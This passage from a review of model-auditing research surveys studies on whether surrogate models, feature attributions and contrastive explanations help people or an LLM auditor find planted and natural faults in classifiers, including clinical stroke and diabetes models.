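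Liu and Yang (2026) ran the largest of these tests on patient data in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained eight models on data from a stroke trial, using four kinds of model and two outcomes, and made three faulty copies of each. One copy underestimated risk for a subgroup, such as women who had lost part of their field of vision. Another reversed the effect of an established risk factor. The third had an abrupt step at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. Astra audited every model three times using only queries, without being told about the planted flaws.

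Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, including all 24 runs on models with a mistreated subgroup. All three misses were on one model, whose reversed risk factor had the weakest effect of those chosen. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was the first problem Astra listed. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws.

In each run Astra also wrote a surrogate. On average, these surrogates explained 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9% for an additive surrogate of the kind an analyst might fit. But they had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the additive surrogate, and Liu and Yang used the list of problems, not the surrogates, to judge whether Astra had detected the flaws. The result shows that an auditor with enough computing power can find large flaws by querying a model, but it doesn't show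 whether a doctor could find them by reading 128 terms.

A simple additive surrogate would have made the subgroup flaws hard to recognize. Suppose a flaw lowers the log-odds by 1 for patients who meet two unrelated conditions, each true of 30% of patients, so that it affects 9% of them. The best additive fit subtracts 0.3 for each condition and adds back 0.09 for everyone, so a reader would see two mild effects instead of a single large one. The surrogate lowers the log-odds by only 0.51 for the affected patients, about half the true amount, and by 0.21 for patients who meet just one condition and are not affected. Liu and Yang's script avoids this by adding a separate term for each candidate subgroup to an additive fit, which recovers the full shift.

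False alarms were a larger problem than missed flaws. Astra reported 1,089 problems that a program could check on the models, and 60% failed the check. For steps and subgroups, passing required an effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. Most of the failed reports described a real effect that was too small to pass, and nearly all of these were small steps in models built from decision trees, whose outputs naturally move in steps. Another 79 described effects that held for some patients but not on average, and 164, or 15% of the checkable reports, described something the program did not find in the model. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on models with no planted flaw.

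### Planted bugs and feature attribution

Most benchmarks with planted bugs test feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. For images, the result is usually a map of the pixels that mattered. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on birds placed against sky and dogs placed against bamboo. The classifier labelled 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal that went with them, so it had clearly learned the wrong cue. The attribution maps highlighted the background, including the maps from LIME and SHAP, which use local surrogates.

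The same methods did badly on a second bug. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images and compared the maps for mislabelled images with those from a classifier trained on the correct labels. The maps were much alike, scoring between 0.73 and 0.99 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. In a third test, they reset some of a network's internal weights to random values, and the maps from several methods barely changed. A method that passes a test on one kind of fault may therefore be useless for another.

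Detection also depends on knowing what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to estimate bone age from X-rays after adding a hospital tag to the images of the youngest children. Attribution maps highlighted the tag when an image contained one, but they tended to do so even for models that ignored it. Another method, TCAV, which measures a model's dependence on concepts that the user names, exposed the tag when it was one of those concepts. When the user tested only clinical concepts, the results for the faulty model and a sound one were statistically indistinguishable. All the attribution methods struggled with a blurred background, which is hard to see even when one knows about it. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way of scoring the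 methods and concludes that some may detect unknown spurious signals.

None of these benchmarks included a global surrogate, so their results do not directly apply to surrogates. Unlike TCAV, a surrogate fitted to tabular data has a curve for every recorded feature, so readers do not need to suspect a feature beforehand. In the humidity test, someone just browsing the curves could have seen the bump. This advantage disappears if the faulty cue is not a recorded feature. For example, an additive model of bone age built on clinical measurements would have no curve for a hospital tag.

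### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Planted faults are usually large. In the stroke models, the planted steps and subgroup errors changed the log-odds by 1, enough to lower a predicted risk from 50% to 27%. The small steps that Astra reported in the models built from trees had a median size of 0.15, enough to lower a risk from 50% to 46%. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) added a watermark to different shares of the zebra images in a training set to vary the strength of a planted cue. A summary of attribution maps clearly revealed the watermark's influence when at least 15% of the zebra images carried it. Natural cues may be rarer or less reliable than a watermark on 15% of a class's images.

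Experimenters also tend to plant the kinds of fault they are prepared to find. Liu and Yang didn't mention planted flaws in their prompt, but they asked for subgroups, reversed effects and abrupt steps, and their script searched for exactly those. They acknowledge that the study doesn't show what a language model would find without being told which kinds of flaw to look for. Every planted subgroup was also a combination of two or three recorded features, whereas a natural one may depend on something the hospital never recorded.

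A planted fault is usually the only fault in the model, and experimenters sometimes have to work to make sure of this. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) describes small networks that each made between 2,742 and 5,803 errors on test requests, probably because their training had left parts of the input space uncovered. These networks could not serve as fault-free controls, so the study used networks that were close to correct apart from one planted flaw. But the rejected networks may be more like what an analyst meets in practice, where several faults can overlap and nobody has a correct copy to compare against.

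In a model with no planted fault, an odd pattern may be an error, noise or a real discovery. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight clean stroke models. Only 11% replicated in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. Some of the rest may be real but too weak to confirm. Still, much of a faithful description of a flexible model seems to describe noise that the model has learned.

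Tan and colleagues report one fault that nobody had planted. The organisers of a credit-scoring competition had listed 16 features whose effects should run in one direction only. The surrogate's curves for a neural network did so for 15 of them, but the curve for the months since a person last opened an account rose where it should have fallen. When they varied this feature in the network's own inputs, the predictions rose for 70% of the cases, which confirmed the reversal on average. Partial dependence and two other global explanations also showed the reversal.

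## Experiments on whether people find errors with surrogates

The people who found the reversed credit curve had fitted the surrogate themselves and had a list of expected directions to check it against. Finding errors is harder for someone who receives a finished surrogate. Experiments with these readers have mostly tested whether they can tell what the surrogate does. Readers need that skill to find a fault, but they can understand a surrogate perfectly and still accept every mistake it copies from the classifier.

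### Reading a surrogate correctly

Bastani and colleagues recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning and showed them two explanations of a random forest that predicts diabetes risk. One was a 31-node tree from their own extraction algorithm. The other was a rule list, a chain of if-then-else statements where the first that fits a patient decides the label. The students answered five questions about each explanation and skipped any they could not work out in a minute or two.

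For one question, the students had to say whether the tree labels patients over 50 as high-risk if they are otherwise healthy and take no medication. For another, they had to choose which group of patients a hospital programme that helps smokers quit should target, according to the tree, to lower diabetes risk. This meant finding the part of the tree where smoking changes the label.

Overall, students were more accurate with the tree than with the rule list (p = 0.02), although the tree was much larger. They had particular trouble with a question about the list's conditional structure, where 65% (about 30 of 46) saw that only the first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. On the corresponding question about the tree, 91% (about 42) answered correctly. A line in a rule list applies only if no earlier line does, so readers have to keep the earlier lines in mind, whereas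 the path to a leaf in a tree contains all the conditions. Differences between the questions may also explain some of the gap, because Bastani and colleagues had to adapt each one to the structure of the explanation.

A correct answer about the tree could still be wrong about the forest, and Bastani and colleagues checked for this. Some questions were about the label for a group of patients defined by a condition $C$, such as being at least 41 years old. For these, the true answer was the label that the forest $f$ gives most often to such patients:

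$$y=\arg\max_{y}\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[f(x)=y\mid C\big].$$

Here $P$ is the estimated distribution of patients from which the algorithm also draws its invented cases. Other questions were about a change, such as whether quitting smoking would lower the predicted risk of smokers over 41. For these, Bastani and colleagues compared the forest's average output before and after the change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[f(x)\mid C,\text{do}(C')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[f(x)\mid C\big].$$

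The term $\text{do}(C')$ means setting a feature to a new value, in this case turning smokers into non-smokers. A negative result means the forest predicts a lower risk after the change.

One of the five questions did not fit either form. On the other four, all of the tree's answers matched the forest's, but only three of the rule list's did, so a student who read the rule list perfectly would have learned something false about the forest. But four questions are very few, and random answers to four yes-or-no questions would all match one time in 16. The check on labels is also lenient, since it counts a match even if the forest gives the other label to nearly half the group.

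The forest predicted the recorded diagnoses poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24, so it must have made many errors. But the experiment measured how well students understood the explanations, not whether they could find those errors.

A second part of the study came closer to testing whether people find errors. Students read explanations of a program that balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. In theory, the correct push should not depend on where the cart is, and one question was whether the tree satisfied this property. It did not, and Bastani and colleagues warn that the program may therefore do badly when the cart starts in a different position. Most students answered every question correctly, both with the tree and with an alternative set of rules. Anyone who answered the question about the cart's position correctly had recognised a real weakness in the program.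 However, the wording of the question gave them a description of what a sound program would do, and a doctor reading a tree about diabetes has no such description to check it against.

Good design can make surrogates easy to read. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) tested a diagram that arranges surrogate rules as a tree and puts all conditions on the same feature in one column. After a short training session, 24 students answered ten scored questions about a loan model. At least 22 students got each question right, and 233 of the 240 answers were correct.

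Two of those questions were about error rates. Each node in the diagram has a shaded area for the cases that the original model got wrong, so the students only had to compare shaded areas. The surrogate's rules define the groups of loan applicants, and the shading adds the recorded outcomes to show which groups have the most errors.

### A data error in the bicycle records

Tan and colleagues came closest to testing whether a global surrogate helps people detect an error. Their 50 participants were doctoral students in science and technology or people with a college education who had taken a machine-learning course. Each person saw one explanation of the neural network for hourly bicycle rentals and answered questions about it. In the last question, Tan and colleagues told participants that the data contained one error and asked where it might be. Participants could answer that they could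 not find it.

The error concerned the seasons, with demand low in spring and high in winter, the opposite of what most people would expect. Like a confounded pattern, it would probably not have shown up in a test on held-out records.

Three of the six displays in the study included the season.

| Display | People | Caught the error | Share | Average time for all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
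| Curves for five features | 12 | 4 | 33% | 11.7 minutes |
| Tree with four levels | 12 | 1 | 8% | 17.5 minutes |
| Five rules | 6 | 0 | 0% | 14.9 minutes |

The group sizes are based on an even split. Tan and colleagues state only that 24 people saw either the curves or the tree and that 12 saw either the rules or a linear model, but the percentages they report fit these sizes.

Three more people found the error with the curves than with the tree. If five of the 24 people would have found the error with either display, random assignment alone would put at least four of them in the same group about 32% of the time. By the usual formula, a study would need about 38 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 33% and 8%. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it is weak evidence that curves are better for finding errors.

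The curves may make the error easier to find because the season curve puts all the seasons side by side in one plot, where a high winter is easy to see. In the tree, the season first appears below other features, so a reader has to compare separate branches to work out its effect. People with the curves also noticed more of the ordinary patterns. About nine of those 12 people described peaks in demand in the morning and late afternoon, and nobody with the four-level tree did.

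The simpler displays made some tasks easier but made this error impossible to find, because they left out the season. Fourteen people saw curves or a tree for only the hour and the temperature, and six saw a linear model of the same two features. Everyone with the two-feature tree could work out how the prediction changed when the temperature rose, compared with a quarter of those with the larger tree. All six people with the linear model described demand as rising through the day, which was true of that model but missed the two peaks.

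No group worked with only the black box, so the study compares surrogates with each other but cannot show whether any of them is better than no surrogate. Averaging the network's predictions or the recorded rentals by season might have revealed in less than 11 minutes that winter was odd.

The task was also easier than a real audit because people were told that there was exactly one error, whereas an analyst does not know whether there are any. Tan and colleagues report how many people caught the error but not how many named the wrong feature. A display that made people suspicious of every feature could therefore have scored well, even though it would waste an analyst's time.

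### Exploring a model with visual tools

Developers of visual tools for surrogates have usually evaluated them by watching experts explore a model. Such studies are closer to an analyst's actual work but harder to score, because nobody knows in advance what there is to find.

*Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019) tested a tool that shows a surrogate tree next to a table of its rules. The table gives the fidelity of each leaf. Users can collapse branches, which is necessary because faithful trees are often large. For one model of credit data, a tree needed 353 nodes to match all of the model's labels, and a tree with 111 nodes matched 94% of them.

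Di Castro and Bertini asked five people with long experience of machine learning to practise on a small dataset about flowers and then use the tool to describe a model of the credit data. Two of them spent almost an hour on it and drew many conclusions about how the features related to the labels. One spotted many outliers in the pie charts that summarise each leaf. An outlier may be an error, a rare but correct case or a flaw in the surrogate, and Di Castro and Bertini do not report which these were. They did not plant a fault for participants to find, and they call their evaluation preliminary.

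Yuan and colleagues recorded in more detail what experts look for. They gave seven practitioners at a banking company a model that predicts whether borrowers will default, and asked them to write a summary of its behaviour. The practitioners used a tool called SuRE, which shows the surrogate rules as text and in the tree diagram from the student test. During sessions of 90 to 120 minutes, they said aloud what they were trying to find out. Yuan and colleagues collected 63 questions this way and sorted 53 of them into seven types.

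Twenty-one of the 53 questions were about how features relate to predictions, and SuRE fully supported these. Only three were about what leads to errors. Yuan and colleagues judged that SuRE partially supported those three, because its rules approximate the model's predictions and not its errors.

The practitioners may have cared more about errors than these three questions suggest. One searched for nodes with high error rates to learn where the model "does not work well", but Yuan and colleagues classified this as a search for rules.

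The seven practitioners almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at a time, although the tool displayed longer rules. Some of the subgroups that Liu and Yang planted in their stroke models combined three features. Even if a surrogate displayed a rule for such a subgroup, a reader might not consider all three conditions together and so miss that the model mistreats it.

Many of the practitioners also wanted to change a threshold in a rule and see what happened, which SuRE did not allow. Those who knew lending well mostly used the rules to test hunches they already had, while the others browsed. This fits the argument by Chen and colleagues that an explanation reveals errors only to people who know something about the task. However, the study had only seven participants, one model and no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the experts found more faults with SuRE than they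 would have without it.

### Seeing a model's workings while using it

Much larger experiments have tested whether people notice a readable model's mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some saw the regression's coefficients, while others saw only the apartment's features and the predicted price. The regression used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

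The regression added \$350,000 to the price for each bathroom, regardless of how many bedrooms the apartment had. It predicted far too high a price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because the two extra bathrooms added \$700,000. To measure whether people corrected this mistake, the researchers recorded how far each person's own estimate was from the model's.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients corrected the model's inflated price less than those who did not. The second experiment, with 750 people, scaled prices down to typical American levels and gave the same result. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but this better understanding did not help them correct its mistakes.

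This difference did not appear in the third experiment, where 1,000 participants estimated the price of all 12 apartments before they saw the model. Those who then saw the coefficients corrected the mistake about as much as the others. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients may have overloaded people with information, so that they failed to notice the apartment was strange. Making an estimate first would have drawn their attention to it.

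The fourth experiment tested this idea by showing half of its 800 participants a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who did not get the message, those who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less. Among people who got it, seeing the coefficients made no significant difference.

The difference in the first two experiments has another possible explanation. Participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price, and those who could see the coefficients guessed higher, which may have pulled up their final estimates. The fourth experiment left out the guessing and the difference still appeared, so the guessing cannot be the whole explanation.

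Participants in these experiments saw the model itself, which was simple enough to read, rather than a global surrogate, and they judged one apartment at a time. Nobody asked them to study the coefficients and list what was wrong with them. The researchers had done something very similar when they designed the experiments. They chose apartments with too many bathrooms because they could see from the coefficients that the model would overvalue these, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. The coefficients therefore helped experts looking for a fault but hindered participants pricing an apartment. This suggests that a surrogate is probably more useful to an analyst auditing a model than to someone using it to decide individual cases.

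### Clinicians shown a biased model

Doctors did not do much better than people recruited online when a model was biased, even though they know far more about their task than the recruits knew about apartment prices. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's acute respiratory failure. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), each clinician saw nine written cases, including two without a model, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. Of the 457 clinicians, 226 also saw heatmaps that explained the predictions by marking the parts of an image that influenced the model.

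According to Healthcare Dive, the standard model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points over the baseline, or by 4.4 points with explanations. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Explanations recovered 2.3 of those points, which was not statistically significant.

The heatmaps did reveal the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says they explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw the heatmaps still did not recover most of their lost accuracy. This may be partly because discovering a model's bad reason does not tell a doctor the right diagnosis. Three biased cases may also be too few to make a pattern obvious.

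Each heatmap explained a single prediction, so this study did not test a global surrogate either. A surrogate might have shown the bias as a one-line rule about patients over 80. Clinicians could then have learned about the bias before seeing any patients, but they would still have had to remember the rule and disregard the model when the rule applied.

Explanations may add little even when a model helps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans under three conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% without a model, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the parts of the scan that mattered. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The maps were also local explanations, and the accuracy figures combine cases where the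 model was right with cases where it was wrong.

### Local against model-centric explanations

A more recent comparison, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), only partly contrasts local explanations with global ones. It reanalysed two experiments in which people accepted or rejected applications with advice from a model. In one, 146 people judged loan applications, and in the other, 96 people judged job applications. Some participants saw how much each feature contributed to the current prediction, while others saw what Cau and Spano call a model-centric explanation.

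In the job task, the model-centric explanation summarised the whole model's behaviour, for example through a set of rules. In the loan task, it was a rule from Anchors, a method that Di Castro and Bertini describe as a source of local rules. The loan task therefore compared two kinds of local explanation, so the results pooled across both tasks cannot show how well a global surrogate works.

In an analysis of 1,066 decisions, when the model was right, the odds of deciding correctly were about 1.5 times as high for people given feature contributions as for people given model-centric explanations. The model's stated confidence had a larger effect, with high confidence nearly tripling the odds.

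Cau and Spano also analysed cases where the model was wrong and reported low confidence. The results depended on need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among people low in this trait, about 28% copied the wrong advice when given a model-centric explanation and 11% when given feature contributions. Among people high in the trait, 17% copied it with a model-centric explanation and 24% with feature contributions, so feature contributions seemed to make them more likely to copy the mistake.

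This reversal comes from only 133 decisions and is barely significant (p = 0.041). The percentages are also hard to reconcile with Cau and Spano's regression, which implies that people low in the trait copied wrong advice about job applications 81% of the time with a model-centric explanation. Both experiments measured whether people resisted a wrong recommendation about one applicant, which someone can do without knowing what the model gets wrong in general.

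## Experiments on whether contrast helps readers

A reader can use a tree or a set of curves without asking "why this rather than that?", so whether an explicit contrast makes explanations more useful is a separate question. Experiments on this question mostly involve explanations of single decisions or programs that choose actions, rather than surrogates of classifiers.

Miller argued that people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative, or foil, in mind. A contrastive answer explains the difference between the two, so it can leave out everything they share. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, measured how much shorter such answers are for programs that choose actions from explicit goals and beliefs. In one example, a full explanation of why a program fetching coffee from a staff kitchen got its own staff card contains six reasons, while an explanation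 of why it got its own card rather than a colleague's contains two: it had its own card, and it preferred to use that one. In a simulation with 1,000 randomly generated programs, the typical contrastive answer stopped growing once the full answer had more than about ten reasons.

A shorter explanation can still take more work to use. Suppose nurses already flag patients who are over 70 and have had more than one earlier admission. A tree could describe the readmission classifier as the nurses' rule, except that the classifier also flags patients aged 70 or younger who take more than five medicines. But to work out the label for a 75-year-old, a reader of this tree has to remember the nurses' rule.

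### Predicting what one model will do

In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested whether contrast is worth this extra work. Participants predicted how an agent, a program that chooses an action in every situation, would move next in a maze of 20 by 20 squares. The agent could move up, down, left or right, or stay put. A decision tree described its policy $\pi$, the rule that assigns an action to each position $s$.

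In a complete tree, every leaf named an action. A contrastive tree described the agent by comparing it with a player called Alice, whose policy participants had memorised: move up if the vertical position is below 10, otherwise move down, and stay put if the way is blocked. The contrastive tree computed

$$e(s)=\begin{cases}\pi(s) & \text{if } \pi(s)\neq\pi_{\text{Alice}}(s)\\ \text{“same as Alice”} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

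A contrastive tree is not always smaller than a complete one. If an agent tried to move up everywhere, a complete tree would need only one leaf, but a contrastive tree comparing it with Alice would need at least two because Alice moves up in only part of the maze. Narayanan and colleagues chose policies that gave all four combinations of small and large complete and contrastive trees. Small trees had four or five leaves, and large ones had nine or ten.

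Every tree matched the agent's policy in at least 99% of the positions used to test it. Readers' wrong predictions could therefore hardly come from errors in the tree, as they can with an ordinary surrogate. This separates the effect of contrast from that of low fidelity.

Narayanan and colleagues recruited 87 people online and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions twice. Each of the remaining 51 answered eight questions, one for each pairing of tree type and size combination. All but one recalled Alice's policy correctly when tested halfway through the contrastive questions. The instructions put accuracy before speed, and most answers were right, so the main measure was response time relative to each person's average.

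In the table, a negative *t* means that people answered faster with the complete tree. We estimated the effect size by dividing *t* by the square root of the number of people. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | *t* | *p* | Effect size in favour of complete | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | −1.99 | 0.052 | 0.28 | 86% | 80% |
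| Small | Large | −3.03 | 0.004 | 0.45 | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | −4.33 | 0.00007 | 0.61 | 90% | 80% |
| Large | Small | 0.41 | 0.68 | −0.06 | 84% | 92% |

People were significantly faster with the complete tree when both trees were large and when only the contrastive tree was large. When both were small, the difference in speed was not quite significant. People rated the complete tree as easier when both trees were small (p = 0.002) and when only the contrastive tree was large. No difference in accuracy was significant. For the difference in speed between the two large trees, Narayanan and colleagues give p as 0.0074 in their main text and 0.00007 in an appendix. The *t* value fits the smaller figure, and either would be significant after their correction for multiple tests.

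A contrastive tree with half as many leaves did no better than a complete one. But with about 50 people, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.4 or larger, so it could have missed a modest advantage for small contrastive trees. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind may have slowed people down. They also expect contrastive trees to compare better with complete trees that are too large to read comfortably, but they did not test this.

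Narayanan and colleagues excluded 41% of the people they recruited, keeping those who were comfortable reading trees. These participants may be comparable to trained analysts, but the result is weak evidence about patients or the general public. The task probably also favoured complete trees, because participants had to predict what the agent would do in one position at a time. They never had to identify where the agent and Alice differed, which a contrastive tree shows directly.

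### Choosing between two models

Contrast did better in an experiment where people compared two agents. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, made short video summaries of agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and a river. Their program runs one agent and checks at every step what the other would do. When the two disagree, it also follows the second agent for a few steps, so a clip can show both paths on the same screen. Each summary contains the five disagreements that matter most by the agents' own estimates. The alternative was a separate summary of each agent, with five clips of moments when its choice of action seemed most important.

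The three agents had average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Each of the 74 participants saw one kind of summary and chose the better player in every pair. Those who saw disagreements chose the better agent significantly more often in each pair, including the one with close scores. The separate summaries seem to have misled some participants about the best agent, which they called indecisive, probably because one clip showed its frog leaping back and forth between logs.

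In a second experiment, 45 people watched agents drive on a simulated motorway and judged which of two agents showed a trait more strongly. Disagreement summaries led to significantly more correct answers than separate summaries for one pair of agents but not for the other. The improvement was partly due to chance, because the separate summary of one agent showed it only in the bottom lane. People expressed no clear preference between the two kinds of summary.

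The difference between the tasks can explain why contrast helped in Frogger and not in the maze. Participants only had to predict what the maze agent would do, so Alice's policy was one more thing to remember. In Frogger they had to choose between two players, which required knowing about both, and the clips showed them together. Separate clips could show the players in different situations, leaving viewers to guess what the other player would have done in each.

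Contrast may not fully explain the Frogger result, however. Amitai and Amir's program ranks a disagreement highly if one agent ends up in a position that both agents rate as good and the other in a position that both rate as poor. This ranking selects moments that indicate which agent plays better. Showing people the same moments as separate clips would reveal how much of the benefit came from the selection.

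Contrasts within a single agent's behaviour have had mixed results. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, showed people what followed an agent's chosen action alongside what would have followed its second choice. People judged the agents' preferences best when they saw both this comparison and bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each action, rather than either alone. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), counterfactual explanations helped people understand agents' strategies but not choose the right agent for a task. Contrasting what one agent did with what it might have done seems to be a poor substitute for comparing two agents directly.

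### Which explanations people prefer

Participants in the GANterfactual-RL study were dissatisfied with the counterfactuals, even though the counterfactuals had helped them understand the agents. Studies that ask people which explanation they like should therefore be treated separately from studies that measure what people can do with an explanation.

Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions*, found that people generally preferred explanations with a contrast to ones that just followed the tree's path, especially when they had expected a different outcome. The contrastive explanations addressed an outcome that readers were likely to expect. In one example, a tree decided on nursery places. Children in the data who already have good childcare go on the waiting list 54% of the time and get priority only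 11% of the time, yet the tree gave one such child priority. The explanation mentioned the expected outcome, then said that children with good childcare almost always get priority if their parents' employment is challenging and their health is average. An analyst looking for faults has often expected a different outcome too, but Maruf and colleagues collected ratings and did not test whether anyone noticed a mistake.

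In other studies, people preferred fuller explanations. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, had 698 people rank six explanations of a decision in one of six scenarios. Overall, complete explanations ranked highest for understandability, usefulness, trust and general preference. The main exception was a refused loan, where the most popular explanations compared the applicant with a successful one or described what would have led to approval. In an earlier pilot by van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, 82 people tended to favour explanations that gave ample information and covered an agent's whole policy instead of a single action.

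Winikoff's experiment suggests one reason for the inconsistency. Its 104 participants preferred contrastive answers in two of six scenarios and full answers in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. In one scenario where participants preferred the full answer, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive answer explained why the robot had not tossed the pancake instead, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suspects that participants had never considered tossing it, and so were not wondering why the robot hadn't.

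People trusted the systems more when given contrastive explanations than when given full ones. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot, and 3.67 against 3.17 for a search-and-rescue drone. But people given no explanation trusted the systems about as much as those given contrastive ones, and in two scenarios they were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people given a full explanation. The systems in this experiment deserved trust, whereas an explanation that raises trust could do harm when someone is checking a faulty classifier.

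*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) studied people supervising a ship's collision-avoidance system. Participants liked being able to compare the proposed manoeuvre with alternatives, but their answers also indicated a heavier workload.

### Performance with contrastive explanations

Explanations that contrast one decision with another have helped people learn about a task more than they have helped them catch a model's mistakes. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. In 14 of the tasks, most participants had suggestions from a simulated AI that was right about 71% of the time. One-sided explanations listed the reasons for the AI's suggestion, while contrastive explanations compared it with the exercise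 that a model of laypeople's choices predicted many people would pick. For a woman who wanted muscle and flexibility, the contrastive explanation compared pilates with resistance training on those two goals. It left out exercise intensity and her preference for indoor group activities, which the one-sided explanation covered.

Participants then chose exercises without help. Those who had seen contrastive explanations with predicted foils were right 47% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had seen one-sided explanations, an effect size of 0.35. Those who had seen randomly chosen foils were right 41% of the time, but the difference between predicted and random foils was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

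When the AI was wrong, however, people followed its suggestion 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues think this may be because the foil in these cases was an even worse exercise than the AI's suggestion, which made the wrong answer look good by comparison. Contrasting two of a classifier's classes carries a similar risk, since it can explain why the classifier chose one label over another even when both are wrong or the other label is correct.

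van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, ran two experiments, each with 45 people who imagined having diabetes and received advice about insulin doses. Some saw a contrastive rule, such as the temperature at which the advice would change. Others saw two similar past situations with different correct doses, and a control group had no explanation. In the first experiment, the rules helped people identify which factor had decided the advice, but neither kind of explanation helped them predict the advice in new situations. People with rules also felt that they understood the system better, yet across all participants this feeling was unrelated to either measure of understanding.

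In the second experiment, the advice was wrong a third of the time, and participants had learned this from feedback. Those with explanations followed the advice significantly more often than the control group but did not make significantly more correct decisions. The experiments compared two contrastive explanations with no explanation, so they cannot show whether a non-contrastive explanation would have been just as persuasive.

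The form of the contrast may matter too. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate house prices with a model's help. Explanations that gave ranges of feature values that would change the prediction brought people's estimates closer to the true prices, compared with giving no explanation. Explanations that gave a single altered version of the house did not significantly improve estimates, but the two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other. Again, none of the explanations made people better at predicting the model's output for new houses.

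### From these tasks to faulty classifiers

Narayanan and colleagues' result probably carries over to classifiers fairly directly, because a tree that assigns a move to each position has the same form as one that assigns a label to each patient. For a doctor who wants to know how the readmission classifier will label a patient, a complete tree of up to about ten leaves is likely to be at least as good as a list of differences from another rule. A doctor who has used that other rule for years might find the contrast easier than participants who had just memorised Alice's policy did, but no participant in these experiments knew the foil that well.

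Amitai and Amir's result supports showing disagreements directly to an analyst who is comparing an old classifier with a retrained one. But participants in the Frogger study could watch where each choice led, whereas two labels for the same patient don't indicate which classifier is right. Contrast may also help less when a classifier has only two classes. Buçinca and colleagues expect it to be most valuable when there are many options and the foil is less obvious.

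A contrastive tree could also hide faults that a complete tree would show. If neither the nurses' rule nor the classifier accounts for dialysis, a tree that shows only where the two differ would put dialysis patients under "same as the nurses". A complete tree would at least show their label, even without a separate branch for dialysis.

None of these experiments asked people to use a contrastive surrogate to find a systematic error in a classifier. The closest is a 2020 study by Lucic and colleagues, which Röber and colleagues describe. Its explanations of large prediction errors gave the ranges of feature values in which a prediction would have been reliable. Participants were correct on about 81% of the study's tasks, but there was no comparison group without explanations.

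A direct test would also have to separate the effect of contrast from the effect of seeing the outcomes. A tree showing where the classifier's predictions differ from recorded outcomes might reveal more errors than an ordinary surrogate simply because it includes those outcomes. For a fair comparison, experimenters could give one group that tree and the other a complete surrogate with the classifier's error rate marked at each leaf. They could then count the planted faults each group found and the false alarms it raised.

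## Surrogates and mishandled patient subgroups

In 2017, Bastani and colleagues used a surrogate to find a fault nobody had planted in a medical classifier. The classifier was a random forest trained to predict which patients had a high risk of type 2 diabetes, using 384 features that included diagnosis codes, prescriptions and demographic details. The surrogate was a decision tree extracted from the forest, and one of its branches made little medical sense.

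### Diagnoses that seemed to protect against diabetes

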